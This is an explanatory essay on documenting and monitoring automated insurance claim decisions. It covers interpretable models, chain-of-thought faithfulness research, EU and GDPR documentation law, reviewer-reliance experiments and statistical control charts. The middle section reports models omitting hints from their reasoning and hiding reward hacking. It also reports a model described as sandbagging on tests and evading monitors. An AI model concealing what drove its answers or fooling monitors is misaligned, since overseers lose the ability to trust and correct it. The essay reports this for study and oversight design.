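A rule engine's log is faithful because it lists the row that the engine executed, but the facts given to the engine can still be wrong. If the language model mistook mud for rust, the log would faithfully record a decision based on that mistake.

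A neural network has no such rows to list, so organisations often build a second, simpler model that imitates it and present that as the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that these post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful, because a perfect one would be identical to the original model and make the original unnecessary. If the imitation agreed with the insurer's system on 90% of claims, it would give a different decision on 50 claims a day, five times as many as the system gets wrong.

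Even if the two models agreed closely on the results, they might reach them in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. Her argument shows only that imitating COMPAS could not reveal which inputs it used, not that COMPAS was fair.

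Rudin's remedy is to use interpretable models, which people can understand directly. She says that, contrary to the usual objection, these models are often no less accurate on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful fields such as age or repair cost. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the 130-factor forms will contain at least one error.

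The case is much weaker for text and images. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she thinks designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. She wrote in 2018, before organisations used large language models to read claim letters, and nobody has a short list of rules that can do that job.

The insurer could still limit how much of its system is opaque. Once the language model has extracted the facts, the scoring model works with structured data, so the insurer could replace it with a short table that assigns points for facts such as rust or a loss in the first fortnight. The language model would remain opaque, but its output would be statements such as "rust visible", which a person can check against a photograph. This works only if a manageable number of facts is enough to decide the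 claim.

### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Many organisations will let a language model make the whole decision and keep its written reasoning as the documentation. Before answering, reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. This text resembles a log, but the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, and it may omit what drove the answer.

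In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often this happens. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their method and repeats it with other models. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. The hint might be the opinion of a supposed professor, or an answer key that the model apparently should not have seen. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint has probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the hint.

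Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so detail does not indicate that an explanation is complete. Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward through a shortcut. When training made models use the hints more, they disclosed using them less than 2% of the time.

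These figures don't apply to all models. Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as disclosure. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

It also matters which text the organisation keeps. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, separately searched the reasoning and the final answers of the same 12 models in 10,506 cases where they had given the hinted wrong answer. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer that a user would see. In 11.8% they appeared in neither. The search was crude because it counted words such as "source" or "pattern" whatever they referred to. Some of the wrong answers may also have been mistakes the model would have made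 without a hint. But the gap between the two texts is large enough that an insurer which stores only the final rationale should expect to lose a lot of relevant information.

Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) object to calling every such omission unfaithful, because any short account must leave out most of the huge number of small influences on a model's computation. They took chains of thought that failed the hint test and replaced them with an ellipsis. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, so the written reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

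They also generated 128 responses per question to see whether a model that omitted the hint once would mention it in another attempt. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or a visual pattern. Some omissions therefore seem to result from compression and others seem systematic.

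The distinction between a model compressing its reasoning and misrepresenting it is important for research on how models reason, but it is less of a comfort to a customer. An insurer normally stores one rationale per claim, and if that rationale leaves out the factor that decided the case, the customer can't challenge that factor either way.

Incomplete reasoning can still help people detect misconduct. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well someone reading a model's chain of thought can tell that the model is doing something it shouldn't. Monitorability may be declining. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over what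 appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it, and could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. An insurer has little reason to fear that its claims system will sabotage it, but would be unwise to use stated reasoning as its only documentation, because the next model may reveal less. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

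### What the law requires organisations to document

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed documentation duties, although they don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems and fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name.

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including the intended purpose, the general logic and main design choices, the origin of the training data, the test results, the known limits, the arrangements for human oversight and the changes made over time. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 13 requires instructions for the organisation using the system, covering how accurate it is, where it may fail and how to interpret its output and logs.

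These articles mostly produce specifications and model documentation. The logs required by Article 12 must help people identify risks and monitor the system. But for most systems, the article doesn't specify which fields a decision record must contain, so a provider could comply without storing the threshold behind each refusal.

An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The insurer's motor claims may never fall under these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention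 motor claims.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22 in February 2025. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) recounts that an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her an apparently unfaithful explanation. According to the Austrian court, it suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual profiling had rated her as not creditworthy.

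The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

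The insurer could use its decision record to meet much of this standard. It could tell the customer that her claim scored 74, that it pays claims scoring below 70, and what her score would have been without the rust. The generated rationale alone would not be enough, because it describes neither the score nor the threshold.

The insurer might argue that this right does not apply, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing and a handler approved the refusal. That argument is weak if the approval is nominal. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these are still under negotiation.

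More practical guidance comes from the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which the European Data Protection Supervisor published in May 2026. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and not a test of legal compliance, though the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful to other organisations too. On documentation, it asks whether:

- users receive a plain-language summary of the system's logic or of the reasoning for each decision;
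- clear evidence shows that all decisions are traceable to the grounds and justification used;
- the organisation records and analyses every override;
- auditors examine a fixed share of the decision logs, for example 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes in the sample;
- the organisation re-evaluates its oversight procedure when it updates the system, because a change in the logic can make earlier training obsolete.

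Other checklist items concern the reviewers: a maximum workload per shift, independent review by more than one person for high-stakes decisions, authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and regular tests with simulated anomalies. The EDPS adds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the organisation should fix the underlying problems before putting it into production.

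For the insurer, a 10% sample means 50 decision records a day. If the wrong threshold causes three refusals a day, about one will appear in the sample every three days. The auditor will notice the mistake only by comparing the recorded threshold with the approved one, which the checklist does not specifically require. The closest item requires traceable grounds but doesn't explain how to establish that the stated grounds are the ones the system used, so an insurer could easily meet it with the sentence about rust.

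## Whether records and explanations help people catch errors

Writing down how a system reached a decision could reduce harm in three ways. A reviewer might notice a mistake before the decision takes effect, an auditor might find a pattern in the records months later, or the people required to document the logic might realise that it makes no sense and change it. Many experiments have tested the effect on reviewers, with mixed results. The evidence on auditors comes from individual cases, and the evidence on the duty to document is mainly about whether organisations comply with it.

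### Explanations that persuade

Seeing the reasons for a decision ought to help a reviewer spot a bad one, and several early studies found that people decided more accurately when an AI system gave explanations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the people were, so anything that made people accept more of its answers would have raised their accuracy. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI got 87% right by itself.

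Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that most influenced the AI.

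The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people got 89% right without an explanation and 88% with one. On both beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, people who saw such an explanation did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could see those mistakes unaided and so learned to rely on the AI less.

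### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for such disappointing results. Overreliance means accepting wrong AI outputs, so its rate is 100% minus the catch rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right, whereas psychologists often attribute overreliance to bias. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer.

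One experiment used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. Participants had to pick the correct exit from four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand. When the researchers wrote the route out in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned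 them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The argument resembles Lijo's model of checking time, except that it considers the burden on the reviewer, not on the organisation. If a missed error causes the insurer's handler an hour of extra work, then at an error rate of 2% the handler should spend at most 72 seconds checking each claim. Suppose it takes ten minutes to assess a claim from scratch, three minutes to compare a long rationale with the policy and all four photographs, and 20 seconds to look at one photograph in which the system has circled the rust. Only the last check is worth doing, and only that one fits into the 58 seconds the handler has. An explanation therefore helps when it takes less effort to verify than the answer does, and little enough that the reviewer will bother.

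The check must also be able to reveal the error. Even an explanation that is very easy to verify can be useless if it doesn't name the real cause. In the mazes, checking could always reveal the error because the researchers made every wrong route cross a wall. In the refused claim for the dented door, the mistake was in the threshold, so a quick look at the rust would only have made the handler more confident in a wrongful refusal.

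### Rationales written by language models

Language models give fluent explanations whether or not their answers are right, so the explanations are hard for reviewers to judge. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional model called Theta, half of which were wrong. The researchers varied whether a response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

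*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve them. Again, half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a separately written case for the answer, or a case for and against the answer. The rates below are based on how often people in both studies accepted right and wrong answers.

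| What people saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | |
| Answer only | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Sources | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | |
| Answer only | 46% | 40% |
| Full reasoning trace | 46% | 25% |
| Summary of the trace | 49% | 34% |
| Case for the answer | 42% | 26% |
| Case for and against | 53% | 32% |

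The false alarm rates are far higher than the insurer's 1% because the researchers chose questions that people find hard. The changes in the rates matter more than their levels. In Kim's experiment, an explanation lowered both the false alarm rate and the share of errors caught, so people became more willing to accept whatever Theta told them. They also rated the justification for wrong answers almost as highly as the one for right answers (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). The one-sided case in Palod's experiment had a similar effect.

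People caught a larger share of errors and raised fewer false alarms when answers came with links to sources. This fits the condition that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check, since a link lets people check it against something the model didn't write. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model's answer was wrong, people got 37% of the questions right if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people open more links.

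Contradictions in explanations also helped people catch wrong answers. In one explanation, Theta claimed that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Such contradictions are among the easiest errors to check, but people still missed or ignored most of them.

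In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a model's full reasoning trace accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, and people who saw only the answer accepted 54.2%. The trace helped people accept more of the right answers. For full traces, then, the figures don't support the study's conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the case for and against an answer caught the highest share of wrong answers, but each group had only 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. The result is still consistent with the small benefit that Recchia's team found when people read a model's arguments for both options.

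In 83% of judgments, people in the study said the one-sided case helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the actual reasoning trace. But a different model had written the one-sided case afterwards, without any information about how the first model had reached its answer.

An explanation can help the insurer even if it lowers both the reviewer's catch rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose the catch rate falls from 60% to 50% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Each day, the reviewer misses one more AI error but overturns about two fewer correct decisions, so the number of wrong decisions falls from about nine to about seven. But if a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the explanation makes things worse.

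### The task and the format

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the same sort of explanation can help people on one task but not on another. On LSAT questions, people who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors, while people who also saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5%. The group that saw explanations also accepted more of the AI's right answers and scored 72.5% overall, above the AI's own 60%. Explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal's experiment, helped less.

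Explanations brought no such gain on visual puzzles where people had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, participants got 37% right alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Reading its explanation as well made them more confident but no more accurate (49%).

The effort needed to check an explanation would account for the difference. A reader can compare an argument about a paragraph with the paragraph itself, but has to translate a verbal description of a pattern back into shapes before checking it. However, Cohen and colleagues didn't measure how long checking took, and had only 20 people in each group of the main experiments. Their LSAT result also conflicts with Bansal's, perhaps because the newer model wrote better explanations. For the insurer, this suggests that a written rationale will be more useful for a dispute about policy wording than for a photograph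 of a car door.

The layout of an explanation also affects how well people find errors in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) presented correct reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats and planted one error in some of the examples. Fifty people looked for the faulty step. With a plain list of steps, they found it 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct examples. With a format that sets out a plan before carrying it out, they found it 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2%. More people preferred the planned format than any other.

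Each person judged only one example per format, so the difference in false alarms amounts to about three judgments. The difference in errors found is harder to dismiss. The 95% detection rate is also striking, since the doctors in Biro's study missed two thirds of the errors. Lim and colleagues asked people to look for mistakes in problems of about four steps, and most of the mistakes were in arithmetic or simple logic. To find the errors in Biro's study, the doctors needed medical knowledge that wasn't in the draft.

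Other experiments help explain why people like explanations that don't help them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust in a model with flawed reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict, and that those who trusted it more noticed fewer errors. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which collected 3,000 human ratings, found that a model's arguments could change what people considered plausible even on everyday matters, where they could have relied on their own knowledge. An insurer that asks its handlers which explanation they like best may therefore choose one that doesn't help them.

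The full record of an AI agent's work may be too long for any reviewer to use. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the overseer would have to follow the agent's reasoning, the tools it selects, the instructions it gives them and its exchanges with other components, all of which appear faster than a person can read. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

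The simplest checks don't need a reviewer. If the screen showed the handler that the system had used a threshold of 70 and that the approved threshold was 80, almost anyone would notice. But software could make the same comparison on all 500 claims and stop those that used the wrong threshold. The handler's time is better spent on things that need judgment, such as whether the mark in the circled part of the photograph is rust or mud.

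### What auditors have found in records

An auditor can run checks that would take too long for a reviewer to repeat for every decision. Comparing the live settings with the approved ones might take an hour, but if those settings applied to 10,000 claims, that is about a third of a second per claim. The auditor can also compare groups of decisions, which reveals errors that aren't visible in any single record.

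In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They had the risk scores of almost 50,000 patients, the data used to calculate them, and separate information on the patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

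The disparity came from the software's design. It used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those the software selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Replaying the decisions would not have exposed the fault, because the software was working as specified. The researchers found it because they could compare the scores with measures of health that the software was not designed to predict.

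Records can also sit unused for years. The UK's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls that appeared in Horizon, its accounting software, which was not AI. During the prosecutions, engineers at Fujitsu, the supplier, kept a log of known errors and how to deal with them, but the branch managers didn't have it. Their lawyers obtained the log during a civil case, and in 2019 it helped persuade a High Court judge that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts.

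These cases show that records can expose a faulty system, but not how often they do, because the faults that auditors miss go unreported. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare similar organisations with and without detailed records, or plant known faults in a system and see which records help auditors find them. Neither case included such a test. The cases do suggest that the insurer should store what happened after each decision, such as appeals and mechanics' reports, and give access to someone who doesn't report to the team that runs the system.

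### Whether a duty to document improves the system

The third possible benefit comes from writing the documents, even if nobody reads them. A manager who must explain in writing why the insurer refuses claims that score above 80 may discover that nobody knows the reason, and order a test. This is plausible, but it depends on organisations taking the duty to explain seriously.

New York City's experience with Local Law 144 gives some reason to doubt that records help people catch errors. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), students checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and the required notices from 13.

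Some of the others were complying with the law. The city's rules apply it to a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. An employer can decide for itself that a human makes the real decision and publish nothing, and an outsider can't tell whether that is true. Having a person approve decisions in name only can therefore excuse an employer from documenting the system that actually makes them.

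Wright and colleagues also found that nearly all the published audits reported selection rates for every group that were at least 80% of the highest group's, a common rule of thumb for checking for discrimination. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

Enforcement was also weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

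Local Law 144 is an imperfect test of documented decision logic because it mainly requires employers to publish selection rates, not the rules or thresholds behind them. Wright and colleagues studied compliance and the Comptroller studied enforcement, so neither measured whether the law improved any hiring tool. Their findings show, however, that a disclosure requirement can produce very little disclosure when the organisation decides whether the requirement applies and the regulator seldom checks.

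The insurer could make its documents harder to ignore by requiring whoever sets the threshold at 80 to write down how many claims they expect the system to refuse because of it. If the prediction is four refusals a day and the system makes seven, someone can see the discrepancy without opening any claims.

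## How continuous statistical checks on outputs work

Comparing seven refusals with a predicted four is a crude version of continuous output checks, the critics' second proposal. The main difficulty is that even if the prediction is exactly right, chance alone will produce seven or more refusals on about one day in nine. An insurer will waste a lot of effort if it investigates every such day, but may miss a real fault if it ignores them all.

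The available checks differ mainly in what data they need and how long the insurer has to wait for it.

| Check | Data needed | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on a single output | The output and the claim record | Before the decision takes effect |
| Output rates against expected parameters | A count of each kind of decision | At the end of the day |
| Drift in inputs | Recent claims and a reference set from a period when the system worked well | At the end of the day or week |
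| Measured error rate | Correct answers for a random sample of claims | After days for a second assessment, after weeks or months for appeals |

### Hard limits and expected rates

A hard limit is a rule that no single output may break. The insurer's software could block any payment that is above the sum insured, on a lapsed policy or larger than the repair estimate. Of the checks in the table, only this one can stop an individual decision before it takes effect. But it catches only outputs that could never be correct, and most wrong outputs are not of that kind. Wrongly refusing a £1,240 claim for a dented door breaks no limit, because the system is supposed to refuse some claims of that size. Tightening the limits soon delays correct payments. If 4% of correct payments exceed £5,000, a limit at that amount will hold up about 18 of them a day.

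Expected parameters, such as the share of claims denied or the average payment, apply to groups of outputs. Suppose the insurer should deny 10% of its claims. It needs to get that figure from claims that people have assessed carefully. If the system has always denied too many claims, a baseline taken from its past decisions will make the fault look normal.

The insurer can then plot each day's denials on a control chart. The usual limits, which *P Chart* sets out, lie three standard deviations either side of the expected proportion:

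p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.10 and n = 500, the insurer expects 50 denials a day, with a standard deviation of 6.7 claims, or 0.0134 as a proportion. It investigates if the count falls below about 30 or rises above about 70. When nothing is wrong, that will happen roughly once in 400 days.

If the denial rate rises to 13%, the expected count is 65, which is still inside the limits. The count will exceed 70 on about one day in four, so the insurer will wait about four days on average for an alarm. At 15%, the count will exceed 70 on about seven days in ten. At 12%, it will do so on only about one day in 13, although that rate means ten more refusals a day.

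### Why a cumulative-sum chart finds small shifts sooner

The daily chart is slow to find small shifts because it judges each day separately. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that this ignores useful information from the recent past. A single day with 60 denials is unremarkable, but if the true rate were still 10%, a five-day average of 60 would occur less than once in a thousand.

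A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), and engineers have long used it in quality control. Each day the insurer calculates

new total = max(0, old total + today's denials − 50 − allowance).

The allowance keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating in the total. It is usually half the size of the shift the user wants to detect quickly. The insurer wants to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so it sets the allowance at 3.35 claims. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the total from going negative, so a run of days with few denials cannot hide a later rise. The alarm threshold here is five standard deviations, or 33.5 claims. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects falls in the denial rate.

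In this invented series, the true rate rises to 12% after the third day.

| Day | Denials | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0 − 5.35, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 0 + 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 46 | 1.65 − 7.35, raised to zero | 0 |
| 4 | 61 | 0 + 7.65 | 7.65 |
| 5 | 57 | 7.65 + 3.65 | 11.30 |
| 6 | 66 | 11.30 + 12.65 | 23.95 |
| 7 | 54 | 23.95 + 0.65 | 24.60 |
| 8 | 63 | 24.60 + 9.65 | 34.25 (alarm) |

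The alarm comes on the fifth day after the change, although no day had more than 66 denials. To estimate the new level, the insurer divides the total by the number of days since the total was last zero, then adds the allowance and the expected 50, which gives 34.25/5 + 3.35 + 50 = 60.2 denials a day.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average times to an alarm for both charts, which are converted to the insurer's claims below. The figures assume bell-shaped data with a constant spread, so they are only approximate for counts of denials.

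| True denial rate | Extra denials a day | Days to alarm, daily chart | Days to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 10.7% | 3.4 | 155 | 38 |
| 11.3% | 6.7 | 44 | 10 |
| 12.7% | 13.4 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 14% | 20.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

At a denial rate of 11.3%, about 290 extra denials would occur before the daily chart raised an alarm, compared with about 70 for the CUSUM. The daily chart detects large shifts slightly faster, so organisations often run both.

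Neither chart would quickly catch the mistyped threshold that wrongly refused three claims a day. The daily chart would take about five months on average to raise an alarm, and the CUSUM between six and seven weeks. Comparing the threshold in use with the approved one would reveal the error on the first day, so statistical checks are more valuable for faults that nobody thought to write a rule about.

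### False alarms, delay and what to do after an alarm

A lower alarm threshold detects faults sooner but raises more false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives four standard deviations as a common threshold. At that threshold, the insurer's CUSUM would detect a rise to 11.3% in about eight days instead of ten, but it would raise a false alarm every 168 days on average instead of every 465.

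*KAISEN* (2026) reports a test of this trade-off on models that predict 16 diseases. In each of 48 runs, the researchers introduced an artificial shift partway through and monitored the model with a CUSUM. Raising the threshold from four to eight standard deviations cut the number of false alarms from 59 to 11. It also reduced the number of shifts detected from 41 to 38 and increased the median detection delay from zero to two monitoring periods. At the lowest threshold, all the false alarms came from only 11 of the 48 runs, so a user could have had none or many.

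False alarms also become more common when the baseline is slightly wrong. If the insurer estimates its 10% from 25 days of claims, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.27 percentage points. If the true rate is 10.27%, the CUSUM with the higher threshold would raise a false alarm about every 190 days, more than twice as often as planned. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a similar problem with the standard deviation. Estimates of it are too low about half the time, which makes the limits too narrow. People then look for causes that don't exist or make needless adjustments that increase the variation.

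Splitting the data creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose the insurer handles 20 claims a day from each of 25 postcodes, and the system starts denying 20% of claims from one of them. Total denials rise only from 50 to 52 a day, so the overall charts are nearly useless for detecting the change. A chart for that postcode with an alarm set at seven denials in a day would take about 12 days on average to detect it. But with 25 such charts, the insurer should expect a false alarm somewhere about every 17 days. That may be acceptable if the aim is to find unfair treatment of one group. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes a similar use of CUSUM charts to follow the share of cancers that an AI system finds when the mix of patients changes.

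An alarm shows that the number of denials has changed but not why. A hailstorm might bring in hundreds of claims that the insurer should nearly always pay, so the denial rate would fall even though the system was working properly. Risk adjustment deals with this by giving each claim its own probability of denial. If a day brings 400 ordinary claims with a 10% probability and 100 hail claims with a 2% probability, the insurer should compare the number of denials with 42 instead of the 50 it would expect from 500 ordinary claims.

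The insurer also needs to decide in advance who investigates an alarm and what would make them suspend the system. Organisations often haven't done this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Participants also complained that there were no standards for this kind of monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure.

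After fixing a fault, the insurer can restart the CUSUM at half its alarm threshold instead of zero, in case the fix didn't work. This cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 days to 6.4 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

### Drift in inputs

A system can also get worse because the claims have changed. To check for this, the insurer compares recent claims with a reference set on features such as repair cost, vehicle type and photograph quality. The insurer doesn't need to know the correct decisions, so it can do this every day. It could compare this month's claims in one batch or track the difference as claims arrive. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of such methods, recommends continuous tracking for gradual drift. It describes a study of COVID-19 audio recordings that applied a CUSUM to a measure of how much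 the new recordings differed from the old ones.

However, drift in the inputs doesn't necessarily mean more errors. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a model to recognise clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images that were blurred, had a zigzag drawn across them, or had the digit moved sideways or up and down. Only the moved digits consistently caused a serious drop in accuracy. To a human eye this is arguably the mildest of the distortions, so people who looked at the images to decide which drift mattered would probably have chosen the wrong one.

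The correct decision can also change while the inputs look much the same, for example if fraudsters learn which photographs get a claim paid and start sending copies of them. Drift in inputs is therefore a good reason to check more claims, but monitoring for drift is a poor substitute for those checks.

### Measuring the error rate

To measure the error rate, the insurer needs correct answers. It could draw 50 claims at random each day and have an experienced assessor decide them again. The assessor shouldn't see the system's decision, because people tend to stay close to a proposed answer, as the Greek teachers did with the proposed grades. The sample also has to be random. Appeals help identify wrongful refusals but not wrongful payments, because the people who receive those payments don't appeal.

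The insurer will want to check the results every day, which makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable because each test carries its own chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 5% and the insurer tests each day's sample separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing all the accumulated data each day increases the risk less, because the tests share data, but still increases it. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this in simulations of a standard confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they kept checking as data arrived, the share of simulations in which it had failed at least once quickly rose above 10%.

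One remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the looks, for example by giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. The tenth look then gets less than a thousandth of the total, so only very strong evidence can trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that with this division the bounds didn't get narrower as more data came in. Dividing the risk more evenly helped, but it was still wasteful because it ignored the overlap between the tests.

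They recommend confidence sequences instead. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability, however often and however long someone checks them. Their procedure calculates an upper bound on the pre-deployment error rate and a lower bound on the current error rate, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If performance hasn't worsened by more than that tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen level. The procedure can also handle correct answers that arrive late or in batches.

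Some of these methods rest on an argument about betting. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the insurer's error rate is above 3%, the most it will tolerate. Each wrongly decided claim in the sample multiplies her money by 0.10/0.03, or 3.33, and each correctly decided claim multiplies it by 0.90/0.97, or 0.93. If the true error rate is 3%, the bets are fair, and if it is lower, she loses money on average. In either case, her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. The insurer can therefore check her total as often as it likes and raise an alarm when it reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

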